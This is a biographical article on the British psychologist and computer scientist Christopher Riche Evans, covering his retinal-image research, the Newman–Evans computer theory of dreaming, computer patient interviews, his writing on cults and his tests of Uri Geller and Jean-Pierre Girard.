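# Christopher Riche Evans: psychologist, computer scientist and broadcaster

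## From science journalism to experimental psychology, 1931–1964

Christopher Riche Evans (29 May 1931 – 10 October 1979) was a British psychologist and computer scientist. He spent fifteen years at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the government's measurement and physics laboratory in Teddington, west London, where he studied perception and later how people use computers. He is best known to the public for *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a book for general readers about the coming computer revolution, and for the television series of the same name, which began nineteen days after his death. He came to research fairly late, starting a psychology degree at 26 after serving in the air force and working for several years as a journalist, partly on a spiritualist newspaper.

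Evans came from Aberdovey, a seaside village in Wales, and attended Christ College, Brecon, from 1941 to 1949. Before the war ended, he found a copy of *Astounding*, the American science fiction magazine, in a bookshop. He told Peter Linnett in the interview *The Unimaginable Future* (1976) that the technology in it meant nothing to him, but he could follow the plots, and he saw that these were "speculative stories about a range of possible futures", any of which might come true. *Astounding* also published a good deal on the paranormal. Its editor, John W. Campbell, had followed American telepathy experiments since the 1930s, and after the war he printed stories and articles on telepathy, telekinesis and Dianetics, the system of psychology that L. Ron Hubbard later developed into Scientology. Mike Holliday, in his profile *His Closest Friend* (2016), was not surprised that a devoted reader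 of the magazine took up the subject himself.

After two years' National Service in the Royal Air Force (1950–52), Evans earned his living as a writer and science journalist. He was also active in the Society for Psychical Research, which scholars had founded in London in 1882 to investigate paranormal claims by controlled experiment. He worked as assistant to Maurice Barbanell, the editor of *Psychic News*, and wrote reviews and investigative articles for the paper. Holliday, who had the help of Evans's widow, describes Evans's interest as enthusiastic at first. In 1957 Evans enrolled to study psychology at University College London, graduating with honours in 1960.

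### A summer in Rhine's laboratory

His first post after the degree was a summer fellowship at Duke University in North Carolina under J. B. Rhine, then the best-known experimenter on the paranormal. Rhine and his wife Louisa had set up a parapsychology laboratory there in the 1930s. The engineer Robert Jahn, in a talk printed in *Zetetic Scholar* (1980), defined the supposed powers that such laboratories study. Extrasensory perception (ESP) covers telepathy, the perception of another person's thoughts or emotions; clairvoyance, the perception of hidden objects or events; and precognition, the perception of future events. The rest of the field is psychokinesis, an effect of the mind on physical objects.

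Rhine tested for ESP with cards. In *The Unseen Legacy of Parapsychologist J.B. Rhine*, Horowitz, an admirer, credits him with pioneering the method. The standard pack held 25 cards, five each of five simple symbols. In a telepathy test, one person looked at each card in turn while another tried to name it. In a clairvoyance test, the guesser called the order of a pack that nobody had seen. Luck alone gives an average of five hits per run through the pack, with a standard deviation of about two. A score of nine or more occurs by chance roughly once in twenty runs and means very little, so the case for ESP had to come from long series of runs. For example, an average of 5.3 hits over a thousand runs is only 0.3 above chance, but that is almost five standard errors.

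Arithmetic of this kind can rule out luck, but it can't rule out other ordinary explanations of a small surplus, such as a card back that shows a faint trace of the symbol or a scorer who errs in the hoped-for direction. Critics pressed these points hard around the time of Evans's visit. In 1960 the psychologist C. E. M. Hansel attacked the work of S. G. Soal, a leading British ESP experimenter, in *Nature*. According to The New York Review of Books, one of Soal's assistants told Hansel that she had seen Soal altering figures, and Rhine responded to the affair by inviting Hansel to Duke to go through the records there. Replication was another problem. Jahn, who ran psychokinesis experiments and thought the field deserved more research, conceded that he knew of no fully replicable result in a century of work. The Duke Chronicle's *Parapsychology field tests limits of academic freedom* (1997)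 reports that two Duke scientists were still raising the same doubts about statistics and replication decades later.

Evans stayed at the laboratory for one summer. There he met Nancy Fullmer, a technician of Rhine's whom he later married. By her account, both of them soon lost faith in ESP research and left before the autumn. Their reasons are less certain. Holliday looks for a clue in the Linnett interview, where Evans complained that the science fiction magazines had treated ESP unimaginatively, as one brain passing information to another. Evans thought that if paranormal experiences existed, communication between minds would be "the dullest, least interesting and least likely of the lot". Holliday infers that the card-guessers at Duke disappointed Evans in the same way, because they had turned the paranormal into an extension of the everyday world. That may be right, but Evans was talking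 about fiction, sixteen years after that summer, and his remark would fit just as well if he had lost faith because he watched many card tests and saw no evidence of ESP.

The experience did not turn him against the subject. He later wrote sceptically about cults and psychic claims, and the obituary in *Zetetic Scholar*, where he had been a consulting editor, called him "a true skeptic", by which the journal's editor meant someone who doubted but would still look at evidence. In the same years he was losing patience with science fiction. At the Globe, a London pub where fans and a few writers met, he found that nobody could stand "Billennium", a new J. G. Ballard story that he thought brilliant. He concluded that readers he had taken for an avant-garde had been left behind.

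### Stabilised images at Reading

Back in England, Evans became a research assistant in the physics laboratory at the University of Reading. He worked under R. W. Ditchburn, a physicist who had been studying eye movements since the early 1950s, and wrote a doctoral thesis called "Pattern Perception and the Stabilised Retinal Image".

The research started from the fact that the eyes keep moving even when a person tries to stare at a fixed point. The eyeballs turn through tiny angles in a fine tremor, slow drifts and sudden small flicks. Each rotation shifts the image on the retina by a proportional amount, as Pritchard (1961) explains in *A collimator stabilizing system for the retinal image*. Ditchburn suspected that these involuntary movements were useful. Cells in the visual system respond strongly to changes in light but only weakly to constant light. When the eye trembles, the border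 between a bright area and a dark one moves back and forth across the receptors, so the light reaching the receptors along the border keeps changing.

A rival theory held that the movements sharpen vision. Gilbert (1968) tested it by comparing how much detail people could see with and without the movements, and found that they improved acuity very slightly at most. Their main function seems to be keeping the image visible at all. Blood vessels in the eye illustrate this, since they lie in front of the receptors and cast shadows that move with the eye, and people don't ordinarily see these shadows. *The extraordinarily rapid disappearance of entoptic images* later reported that some of the shadows, once made visible, vanished in under 80 milliseconds.

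To find out what vision is like without the movements, an experimenter has to cancel them. Clamping the eye is hardly practical, so Ditchburn's group let it move and made the picture move with it. The subject wore a tightly fitting contact lens, which turned with the eye and carried a small mirror. A beam of light struck this mirror and passed through a set of lenses and mirrors that brought the target back to the subject's view. Because a mirror that rotates by one degree swings a reflected beam by two, the optics had to halve the movement before the light reached the eye. When properly adjusted, the apparatus kept the image on the same patch of retina wherever the eye turned, producing a stabilised retinal image.

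By the time Evans arrived, Ditchburn and an earlier student of his, Max Clowes, had built an apparatus that compensated for about 99.7 per cent of the eye's horizontal and vertical rotations, according to the 1959 abstract that Sloman reprints in *Experiencing computation* (1984). At that rate, an eye movement of ten minutes of arc displaces the image by about two seconds of arc, much less than the width of one receptor.

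Within a few seconds of looking at a stabilised image, the subject sees it start to disappear. Sometimes the whole figure fades. Often it breaks up, and pieces vanish and return in turn. Evans described the effect as "patterns shifting and changing steadily, a kind of cerebral kaleidoscope". Psychologists were interested in the shape of the pieces. In 1960 Pritchard, who had moved from Reading to McGill University in Montreal, published observations with Woodburn Heron and Donald Hebb on a figure that joined the letters H and B along a shared upright. They reported that whenever subjects still saw part of the figure, it contained a complete symbol, such as a B, a 3 or a 4, rather than random scraps.

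If the image disappeared only because individual receptors had stopped responding, it should fade in patches unrelated to the boundaries of lines and letters. If whole lines and letters come and go, the argument went, a later stage of the visual system must handle each of them as one item, and the brain must assemble what a person sees from such items, which Evans called perceptual units. Researchers disagreed about where the units came from. Hebb believed that experience builds them, so he cared that the fragments were *meaningful*, because a reader has learned the letter B. Others could point to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a line at a particular angle. On that view, the units need not depend on reading.

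The contact lens was the weak point of this research. It was costly and uncomfortable, few people would wear one, and a sceptic could say that it had slipped. Evans's own contribution was to use after-images instead. An intense flash of light through a patterned target in a dark room leaves a long-lasting after-image of the pattern on the retina, where it cannot slip, and anyone with normal sight can see it. Evans and H. C. Bennet-Clark reported in *Nature* in 1963 that patterned targets seen as prolonged after-images also fragment, so the fragmentation was not caused by a fault in the lens. In the same year Evans and D. J. Piggins compared geometrical shapes seen under the stabilising apparatus with the same shapes seen by staring steadily. Piggins and two other colleagues compared all three methods in 1966 and found the same kinds of fragment in much the same proportions. After-images were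 steady enough that Riggs and Schick, in *Accuracy of retinal image stabilization achieved with a plane mirror* (1968), used one as a fixed mark to measure how accurately a contact lens held its image.

Evans published a longer account of the research, *Some Studies of Pattern Perception Using a Stabilized Retinal Image* (1965), in the *British Journal of Psychology*, and others took up the after-image method. In *Image fragmentations with afterimages and in binocular rivalry* (1968), P. K. Smith asked whether any vanishing picture would break up along its lines. He showed ten people a simple geometric figure as an after-image, and also in binocular rivalry, where each eye receives a different picture and the two compete for awareness. All ten saw structured fragments much less often in rivalry, and those fragments were less stable. This makes it more likely that orderly break-up reflects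 how the brain treats an image that stays fixed on the retina, since it does not accompany every kind of visual disappearance.

All of this work relied on what people said they saw, which weakened the inference. A figure under stabilisation can change every second, and calling out "B" is far easier than describing two-thirds of a B with a stray piece of crossbar. John Schuck (1973) raised this objection in *Factors affecting reports of fragmenting visual images* and measured the resulting bias. He also complained that the contact-lens studies had used very few subjects, who were often the experimenters themselves.

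Schuck first had 40 students stare at a glowing HB figure and trace the last fragment they saw on each trial. Among students who drew what remained, 27 per cent of the tracings matched a letter, number or common symbol, compared with 18 per cent of the surviving fragments among those who drew what had disappeared. He then turned the tracings into a film, so that he had a record of what was on the screen, and asked new students to describe the fragments aloud as they changed. Those who named the parts that remained gave meaningful answers 54 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for those who named the missing parts of the same film. About half of the apparent meaningfulness came from how the experimenter asked the question.

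This is evidence against Hebb's version of the theory, but it is less clear how strongly it counts against perceptual units in general. Schuck found that diagonal lines disappeared more often than vertical or horizontal ones, which might roughly fit the idea of innate line detectors. But when two judges sorted the tracings, only about 40 per cent fitted a scheme in which each of the figure's ten lines and curves is either wholly present or wholly absent. About a third needed a scheme with more than twenty parts, which are small enough to begin to look like patches. Some of this untidiness may come from Schuck's method, because his students stared at a real figure and a staring eye still moves a little. After-images avoid that problem and the shortage of subjects, but they don't prevent biased descriptions. Another difficulty is that an after-image fades by itself, whether or not the brain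 is taking it apart.

After finishing his doctorate, Evans joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in 1964. The laboratory dated from 1900 and kept the nation's primary standards of measurement. It had also worked on computing since the 1940s, when Alan Turing drew up the first plan of its ACE machine there (*NPL's History Highlights*, 2023). Evans's new department, the Autonomics Division, aimed to extend the range of problems that computers could handle. The minister Quintin Hogg listed the automatic processing of printed characters and words among its main lines of research (Hansard, 1964). Research on how people recognise letters was clearly useful to engineers who wanted machines to do the same, and some of these engineers already hoped to use computers to understand the brain (IEEE Computer Society, *Edward Arthur Newman*).

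## Research at the National Physical Laboratory, 1964–1979

The division Evans joined soon changed its name. Hogg's July 1964 statement in Hansard concerned the Autonomics Division, but Yardley (1981), in *WISPA*, a thesis on the laboratory's speech research, mentions a "newly formed Computer Science Division" in 1965. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, Donald Davies became superintendent of the Division of Computer Science in 1966. Davies had just proposed packet switching, the method of sending data in small blocks that the internet now uses. Under him, the division worked on data communication, information systems, pattern recognition and man-computer interaction, then the name for the study of how people use computers. The building kept the old name for longer. Evans's widow remembered it as the Autonomics Building, three minutes' walk from the house they moved to in 1971.

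Evans worked first on visual and auditory perception and then on man-computer interaction. Holliday reports that Evans became head of two sections, Speech Recognition and Man-Computer Interaction, and wrote or co-wrote about thirty journal papers, nine of them in *Nature*. He did most of this research with colleagues, who in some cases did nearly all the technical work.

### The computer theory of dreaming

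Evans's best-known scientific idea had little to do with his official duties. In the early 1960s he began to wonder why animals sleep at all, since a sleeping animal can't watch for predators or run from them. He later called sleep "perhaps the most dangerous single thing an animal could do". If evolution has kept such a risky habit, sleep presumably does something vital that an animal can't do while awake. He discussed the puzzle with Edward Newman, a colleague who had helped lead the team developing the ACE computer. They published an answer in *New Scientist* and then, in May 1965, in *Nature*.

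The *Nature* paper, "Human Dream Processes as Analogous to Computer Programme Clearance", compared dreaming to clearing out computer programs. A company's payroll computer, for example, needs new programs whenever the tax rules change, and its operators have to test the new versions and delete the old ones. They do this with the machine off-line, disconnected from its normal work, because a test on a live machine might print real pay cheques. Newman and Evans suggested that the brain needs similar maintenance. Its programs are the routines behind skills, habits and expectations, and each day's experience makes some of them out of date.

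On this theory, the brain is off-line during sleep. It has to shut out the senses because new information would interfere with the clearing. It also has to run its programs without acting on them, which fits the physiology quite well. The muscles go limp during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage in which people most often report dreams. *The Narrative of Dream Reports* (Blagrove, 1989) cites research on cats that adopted postures during REM sleep after surgery had removed this inhibition of the muscles.

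Newman and Evans thought that sleepers are normally unaware of the process and notice a dream only when something disturbs their sleep, or when they start to wake while a program is still running. The conscious mind then catches a fragment of the program, can't tell whether the events are internal or external, and tries to make sense of them. A dream could therefore be strange simply because the dreamer saw only a small part of a process that usually goes unnoticed. Freud, by contrast, had held that dreams disguise disturbing thoughts so that the sleeper can stay asleep.

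They also predicted that someone who went long enough without the opportunity to dream would become less efficient, most probably when dealing with novel situations. This makes sense if old programs can handle familiar tasks but need revising for unfamiliar ones.

Some later evidence was encouraging. Blagrove cites a review that found increased REM sleep after learning. He also quotes James Horne, who describes sleep-deprived people as responding quickly to each stimulus but seeming to treat it as a sudden surprise. That sounds a little like trouble with novelty, but these people had lost all kinds of sleep, so the effect may have nothing to do with dreams.

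Infants' sleep is harder for the theory to explain. Newborns sleep about 16 hours a day, half of it in REM sleep, and the proportion falls as they grow. If dreaming were a check of all the stored programs, adults should need more of it than babies, who have learned hardly anything. Babies also need feedback from the real world to learn how objects behave, and they can't get this with their eyes shut. Blagrove answers that dream sleep may depend on how much a person has recently learned, and nearly everything is new to a baby. This is reasonable, but he then allows that if a great upheaval such as a bereavement did not increase REM sleep, dreams might become more vivid instead. The theory is therefore difficult to test, because it could fit either result.

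Another problem for Newman and Evans's theory is that depriving severely depressed patients of REM sleep often improves their condition, whereas the theory suggests it should cause a breakdown. Blagrove calls this result embarrassing for information-processing theories in general. One reply is that the treatment works by increasing deep, slow-wave sleep, in which case the result would be weaker evidence about dreaming. REM deprivation also may not stop people dreaming, since people woken from other stages report dreams too, though less often and less vividly.

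Perhaps the main weakness was that Newman and Evans offered an analogy but no mechanism. They did not say what a program is in terms of nerve cells, or how the brain would recognise a useless one. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Graeme Mitchison tried to fill this gap in a 1983 *Nature* paper that cites Newman and Evans. They drew on the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Its units are either on (+1) or off (−1), and it stores a pattern by adding a small amount to the connection between each pair of units, in proportion to the product of their values. Given part of a stored pattern, the network settles into the whole. If it stores too many, it starts to settle into false patterns that mix several memories together. The remedy is to start the network at random, let it settle, and then subtract a little of whatever pattern appears. Crick and Mitchison proposed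 that REM sleep does something like this in the cortex, and they called this process reverse learning.

Both theories treat dream sleep as a kind of housekeeping. Newman and Evans thought that the brain revises and practises its useful programs as well as clearing useless ones, whereas in Crick and Mitchison's theory dreaming only weakens the traces that it activates. Crick and Mitchison's theory is easier to examine because other people can simulate it. *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) reports that simulations partly supported their original claim, although in 1986 Crick and Mitchison had weakened it to the claim that dreaming reduces "fantasy and obsession".

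Evans was writing a book on the subject when he died. Peter Evans, a science writer and broadcaster who was apparently no relation, completed it, and it was published in 1983 as *Landscapes of the Night*. In a 1984 New York Times summary quoted in Afflictor's *Dreams Are The Brain's Equivalent Of A Computer's Inspection Of Its Programs*, Daniel Goleman describes dreaming as a chance to integrate the day's experiences with existing memories. This description emphasizes learning more than the 1965 term "clearance" did.

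Recent studies fit the broad idea that the sleeping brain reworks recent experience better than the details. In 2021, *Dreaming of the sleep lab* found that dreams reuse places, people and tasks from a stay in a laboratory but almost never replay a whole episode. In 2024, *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* rejected equating REM sleep with dreaming.

The credit for the theory is hard to divide between Evans and Newman. Evans brought the question about sleep, and Newman knew how computers worked. In a 1981 memoir, Newman called Evans a "brilliant experimenter" and a gifted communicator, but added, "Oddly enough Chris was not very creative". He meant this partly as praise. He thought Evans could grasp other people's badly explained ideas because he did not replace them with his own.

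### Computer interviews

Evans's main applied project was the computer interview, in which a patient answers a computer's questions about symptoms and history before seeing the doctor. *Preserving Patient Stories* (Gibelli, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the United States, where Warner Slack and others were questioning patients about allergies at video terminals in the 1960s. Evans worked on it with Wilfred Card, a professor at the University of Glasgow who wanted to base diagnosis on mathematics. With colleagues, they published a paper in 1970 that compared a computer's questioning of hospital patients with a consultant's, and another comparison of doctors and computers in 1974.

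*The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part One* (Card, 1975), a teaching film, shows how such an interview worked. A question appeared on a screen, and the patient pressed one of three buttons, marked "yes", "no" and "don't understand". The answer determined the next question, so a patient who denied having a symptom skipped the further questions about it. If the patient pressed "don't understand", the computer reworded the question. Card's group also tested medical terms in advance and wanted at least 95 per cent of patients to understand each one. Only 71 per cent understood "heartburn", so the program explained it as a burning feeling below the breastbone before asking about it. Patients who disliked giving a plain yes or no could use a seven-button keyboard with "certainly", "probably" and "possibly" on each side.

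According to the film, 82 per cent of patients had favourable attitudes to the computer, about the same as for a doctor, and up to 49 per cent preferred it. The computer was also said to be comparable to a consultant in accuracy and cost. Card hoped to have the computer calculate the probability of each disease as the answers came in. It would multiply how common each disease was by how likely the patient's answers were if the patient had it, and then compare the results across diseases.

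Evans and his colleagues at the NPL concentrated on how the interview felt to the patient. In 1970 he and P. B. Whittle described a three-key answering system. He also worked with J. Wilson to develop a chatty, reassuring style for the questions. In BFI's *Computer Doctor*, an item with the presenter Michele Brown, he appears at Western Hospital in London, where a trial was testing whether people preferred the computer to a doctor. The arguments for the computer were that there were too few doctors for the number of patients, and that it was cheap, did not get tired and could ask its questions in any language.

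### The Fulham study

The longest of these interviews took place in a general practice in Fulham, west London. *The therapeutic effect of taking a patient's history by computer* (Dove, Wigg and colleagues, 1977) describes a trial with 60 young women, whose average age was 24.5. The paper's ten authors included five general practitioners, one of them Geoffrey Dove, and three people from the NPL, one of them Evans. The women included nurses, secretaries, machine operators and petrol-pump attendants, and their reasons for coming included depression, backache, contraception and sore throats. The authors thought that people often bring the doctor a minor complaint and don't mention what is really worrying them because the doctor seems busy.

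Judy Milne, a 20-year-old psychologist at the NPL, sat in on consultations for three months, then helped write the program. It could explore 43 aspects of a patient's history. About two-thirds of the program concerned the patient's social life, and it included questions about anxieties, phobias and expectations. The patient sat alone in a room furnished like a consulting room and answered by pressing "yes", "no" or "?". At first the questions arrived on a teletype, an electric typewriter that printed ten characters a second and was linked to a distant computer by an ordinary telephone line. A screen replaced the teletype after the first 20 patients. At the end, the doctor received a print-out of her answers without the superfluous material, and the computer erased the answers from its memory.

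Fifty-four of the women completed the program, answering an average of 211 questions in about 90 minutes, or roughly one every 25 seconds including printing time. Earlier medical programs had lasted 20 to 45 minutes. Of the six who did not finish, three had equipment failures, two stopped for unrelated reasons, and one objected and walked out. Most of the others seem to have enjoyed it. They told the doctors they had lost all sense of time, and one was startled by how relevant the questions were to what she had just answered. Better-educated patients were more likely to find the three keys frustrating. One took down the questions in shorthand and later handed in her answers as a long document.

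The claim in the title rests on the doctors' later observations. They found the women relaxed, uninhibited and ready to discuss intimate matters. They also noticed that patients, who pressed "?" about five per cent of the time in the social part of the program, tended to do so on questions that upset them. When a doctor asked one of these questions again aloud, "a story would often emerge". One patient with unusually many uncertain answers turned out to be having private psychoanalysis without the practice's knowledge.

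Dove and colleagues believed that the interview helped because the patient felt she was talking to a doctor she had met. One woman thought he was asking the questions from the next room. The equipment failed to produce a print-out for six patients, which annoyed the doctor until he realised that the patients assumed he knew all about them anyway. These consultations still seemed to go better. So at least part of the benefit came from the patient's own reflection and her belief, mistaken in these cases, that the doctor had listened.

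This is weak evidence for a therapeutic effect. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether 90 quiet minutes with a paper questionnaire or a sympathetic nurse would have worked as well. The doctors who judged the consultations were running the project and knew who had used the computer. They did not measure whether anyone's health improved, and they gave no consultation times to support their claim that the system magnified the time available. The patients were all young women, and the computer was a novelty. Two of the most physically ill patients said it had not helped them.

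Even the finding about introductions is uncertain. Patients did better when a doctor introduced them to the computer, but doctors began doing this routinely only with the second group of 20, when the practice also changed the equipment and the staff stopped interrupting. Any of these changes might have improved the interview. It is also unclear why patients pressed the "?" key. In Card's system, use of the third button revealed badly worded questions. The Fulham doctors took it as a sign of emotion, but some patients may have been confused. The key could still help doctors find topics to raise, even if it didn't always indicate emotion.

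### Mickie and the charge of impersonality

The Fulham practice later used Mickie, short for Medical Interviewing Computer, which ran the interview on a microcomputer. The earlier system had depended on a telephone line and a shared machine that was often slow at busy times. The Home Computer Course, a magazine for beginners, described Mickie as a simple but successful way to give general practitioners an overview of a patient. Nigel Bevan, who worked on Mickie as part of the research Evans had promoted at the NPL, later became an authority on usability and helped write the international standards on it.

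Many doctors thought that such machines would make medicine impersonal, because a computer can't notice a patient's tone of voice or see that she is close to tears. Most of the doctors, medical students and other staff who tried the Fulham program criticised it and doubted that it could help. Dove and colleagues pointed out that the staff, unlike the patients, were not seeking help with a problem. They also suspected that some staff did not want their colleagues to learn about their private lives. This may explain part of the hostility, but it doesn't answer the objection that the machines would make medicine impersonal.

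Dove gave the Guardian a better answer in December 1978, which People's History of the NHS's *Computers as GPs* reprints in part. The device would give a rushed modern doctor the knowledge of patients that "an old-fashioned country GP might have". In other words, the computer would collect the facts and leave the doctor free to talk. Gibelli and colleagues are less optimistic about today's digital questionnaires. They accept that people may find it easier to tell a machine about embarrassing things, but worry that a doctor who already has the answers will hold a shorter, narrower consultation, and that the long conversation in which trust develops will disappear. The Fulham doctors used the print-out to start that conversation, but a practice that used it to see more patients per hour could easily have lost it.

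### Speech recognition and a computer for disabled people

Evans headed the speech recognition section, but the project was originally Newman's. Yardley, who joined it in 1975, writes that Newman had been thinking about workers who tested thermometers and had to keep refocusing their eyes between the scale and the report sheet. If a machine could understand spoken numbers, they would not need to look away. Brian Pay and Roger Manning began the work part-time around 1965. They distorted speech in controlled ways and tested what listeners could still understand, to find out which features of the sound carry the meaning. Pay led the team, and Ralph Rengger later helped to engineer the equipment.

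Their system reduced speech to a short sequence of sound types and durations. It took a sample every hundredth of a second, so it might store "four" as an "f" sound lasting 15 samples followed by a vowel lasting 26. It then looked for the stored word that best matched what the person had said. The system was designed to discard most of the information in the voice so that a small computer could keep up with the speaker. By 1974 it correctly recognised 98 per cent of the words in strings of numerals spoken by a single person, which Yardley considered well ahead of other groups. However, an expert had to spend a great deal of time training it.

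The team used speech to control a slide projector and a simulated aircraft. A pilot medical interview accepted the spoken answers "yes", "no" and "don't know", so patients did not need a keyboard. Evans's part is clearest in these applications. He and Pay wrote a 1978 report on the system and on software that let non-specialists try out ways of talking to a computer.

Holliday also lists a computerised information system for disabled people among the subjects of Evans's later papers. This was probably MAVIS, the Microprocessor Audio-Visual Information System, which dates from the same years at the same laboratory. OneSwitch's *MAVIS (1975-1981)* calls it the first portable computer system to help disabled people with communication, creative work, leisure and control of their surroundings. Someone who could not use a keyboard could operate it with one or two large switches while watching a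 television screen. Photographs show a girl in a wheelchair using it as her mother steadies her hand, and a later version by the electronics company Ferranti displaying a questionnaire. The credits of OneSwitch's *MAVIS and The Tomorrow People* (2021) thank the NPL and Julia and David Schofield. Evans's role in the design is unclear. OneSwitch knows of no surviving machine, but data recovered from the original cassettes in 2026 include all four of its games.

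## Writer, interviewer and broadcaster, 1967–1978

Evans had been a journalist before he became a scientist, and in 1967 he returned to popular writing while working at the NPL. That September he published "A New Look at Vision", a non-technical account of the stabilised-image experiments, in the British science fiction magazine *New Worlds*. Its editor, the novelist Michael Moorcock, had just moved it to a larger format that included science articles as well as fiction. Evans's contributions soon stopped. Holliday suggests that perhaps the arrangement was not what either Evans or the magazine had been looking for.

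An exhibition about computers and creative work drew a much bigger audience the next year. Its organiser, Jasia Reichardt, assistant director of the Institute of Contemporary Arts (ICA) in London, later recalled that its title, *Cybernetic Serendipity*, came out of her conversations with Evans. According to DFK Paris' *Exhibitionary Feedback. On Cybernetic Serendipity*, she brought together 43 composers, artists and poets and 87 engineers, doctors, computer designers and philosophers, and did not tell visitors which were which. Studio International's *Cybernetic Serendipity* (1968) gives the attendance as more than 60,000 in eleven weeks.

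Evans gave a talk there on sleep and dreaming. He also exhibited the Cybernetic Introspective Pattern-Classifier, a device that grew out of his retinal research and offered people the chance to "watch their own cerebral processes in action". It probably used his after-image method, in which case visitors saw a pattern break up and its pieces vanish and return. The slogan was slightly overstated, because visitors could only infer the brain process behind what they saw, and Schuck's study of biased descriptions would soon weaken that inference. Still, the device let members of the public try an experiment on themselves.

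### *Cults of Unreason*

Evans no longer believed the claims he had once investigated for *Psychic News*, but he remained curious about why other people did. In July 1968 the health minister announced that Britain would stop admitting foreign students of Scientology, and on 11 August Evans described the movement's origins in the *Observer*. In *The 'Church' of Scientology*, Rolph repeats Evans's story that L. Ron Hubbard and other science fiction writers met in New York in 1948, discussed how badly existing religions had coped with technology, and decided it was time for a new one. David Gaiman, Scientology's public relations officer, told Rolph that the story had no foundation, though he had earlier written to the *Observer* that Evans's short history was "fairly accurate". Gaiman's letter supports the article in general but doesn't confirm the meeting, for which Rolph cites only Evans.

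Evans's general theory in *Cults of Unreason* (1973) was that science had given people great power over their surroundings and had weakened religious accounts of their place in the universe without replacing them. Most people still wanted "fairly simple, reasonably logical answers" to questions about life and death. A half-educated modern person might no longer trust the Bible but could be impressed by scientific-sounding language. This left an opening for what he called "stop-gap systems", movements that answered religious questions in the vocabulary of science.

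Scientology, which takes up about half the book, is his main example. Hubbard taught that painful experiences leave recordings called engrams in the mind, and that a person who gets rid of them becomes "clear". An "auditor" looks for engrams by asking questions while the person holds two metal cans wired to a simple electrical meter. Rolph notes that Scientologists compared this to the confessional and that some auditors wore clerical collars. He adds that no outsider knew whether the meter did anything except look scientific. Evans found the same trust in instruments among believers in other "black boxes" with supposed healing powers. He also covered people who expected saviours to arrive in flying saucers, and Eastern or imitation-Eastern religions that had spread in the West.

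Evans concluded that Scientology really was a religion, though this did not settle whether auditing worked. He told Peter Linnett in 1976 that he thought he was the first outsider to notice this, and that it probably explained why Scientologists had given him less trouble than almost anyone else, although he had made fun of them. His claim to be first is hard to believe, because the movement was already calling itself a church and publishing a creed in the 1960s. His conclusion supported the movement's public claim to be a religion, so its members had reason to be pleased with it, whatever they thought of his other comments.

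Reviewers enjoyed the book but differed over how much it proved. Ackroyd (1973), in *Distorting mirrors*, called the thesis "a familiar and rather portentous argument" and complained that Evans "tells some funny stories instead" of arguing for it. In support of the thesis, Ackroyd himself pointed out that flying-saucer believers imagine higher beings with better transport rather than better morals, and that one of Scientology's lowest grades, whose members are not allowed to wash or shave, resembles the sinful soul of older faiths. The American science fiction writer Poul Anderson, in his review *Evans, “Cults of Unreason”*, was much warmer, despite the book's "slipshod grammar and proofreading". He liked that Evans admitted some cults meet a need and might become valued parts of society.

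Anderson also observed that a disillusioned believer seldom becomes a rationalist and usually joins another cult. That fits Evans's theory, because someone whose questions remain unanswered would keep looking. It fits equally well with Anderson's suspicion that some people are credulous by temperament, in which case cults might flourish whether or not the churches declined. Spiritualism is an awkward case for Evans because it won a large following in Victorian Britain, when churchgoing was still common. To separate the two explanations, he would have needed to compare recruits with similar people who didn't join, or places where churchgoing had collapsed with places where it hadn't, rather than describe a series of colourful cases. His theory is more convincing about why the new movements of the 1950s and 1960s talked of engrams and spacecraft instead of spirits.

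George Chryssides, a specialist in new religions, objected to the title in 2001, arguing that most groups people call cults have well-defined beliefs. Scientology, with its grades and technical terms, is a good example.

### Testing Uri Geller and Jean-Pierre Girard

In November 1973 the Israeli performer Uri Geller bent forks on BBC television and reproduced a drawing from a sealed envelope. He said he used paranormal powers. *Uri Geller and science* (1973), a leading article in *New Scientist*, invited him to repeat the feats before a committee of six, including a research psychologist and a professional magician. Evans joined the committee, presumably as the psychologist. Geller was enthusiastic at first but eventually refused to take part.

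Geller cooperated with Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff at the Stanford Research Institute in California, who sent a paper about him to *Nature*. In their main experiment, one of them made or chose a drawing while Geller, supposedly isolated, tried to reproduce it by telepathy. They reported thirteen attempts, and Geller declined to answer in three of them. *Nature*'s three referees, one of them Evans, disagreed about whether to publish. The journal printed the paper in October 1974 with an editorial. Time's *New Flap Over Uri* reports that the editorial called the paper "weak in design and presentation" and its details "disconcertingly vague". The editors argued that publication would let other researchers judge the quality of the Stanford work. They thanked Evans for advice that had shaped the editorial, so its criticisms are probably close to his own.

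The vagueness mattered because nobody could estimate the chance of a correct drawing without knowing what Geller might have seen or heard. In *Spoon-bending science*, a July 1977 article for *New Scientist*, Hanlon passes on an allegation by the author John Wilhelm that Geller once left the room during the drawing tests to get a cup of coffee three rooms away. The paper did not mention this.

Hanlon also describes a test in which Evans took a more active part. Charles Crussard, research director of the French metals company Pechiney, had reported 116 cases of metal-bending by Jean-Pierre Girard, who admitted to being a trained magician. In May 1977 Evans and David Davies, the editor of *Nature*, flew to Grenoble and watched Girard bend a few bars. They saw several weaknesses in the procedure. The experimenters had not labelled the bars and had invited Girard to take identical ones home to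 practise with, so he could have bent one beforehand and swapped it in. He also did not always keep the bar in view of the camera.

Three weeks later Evans and Davies returned with James Randi, an American magician who specialised in exposing psychics. Randi and Davies marked the bars with codes, and Evans kept control of the bars before and during the test. These precautions made substitution, the obvious trick, difficult, and Girard gave up after three hours without bending anything. One failure can't prove that he had cheated earlier, and a believer could blame Randi's presence.

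Evans praised Crussard's team for its honesty. He called Girard "quite the best I have ever seen" but said that "everything about Geller shouts fake at you". He remained completely sceptical about both men. By then he had joined the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP), a new American sceptics' group whose other members included Randi, the astronomer Carl Sagan and C. E. M. Hansel, the critic of Soal's card tests.

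### *Pioneers of Computing*

Evans's most lasting work as an interviewer was for the Science Museum in London. He had realised that many of the people who built the first electronic computers were still alive, and in 1975 and 1976 he recorded their memories. The Science Museum's *Set of 20 interviews on audio cassettes 'Pioneers of Computing'* (1976) lists twenty tapes, in two sets of ten. Evans later used the interviews in research for his last book.

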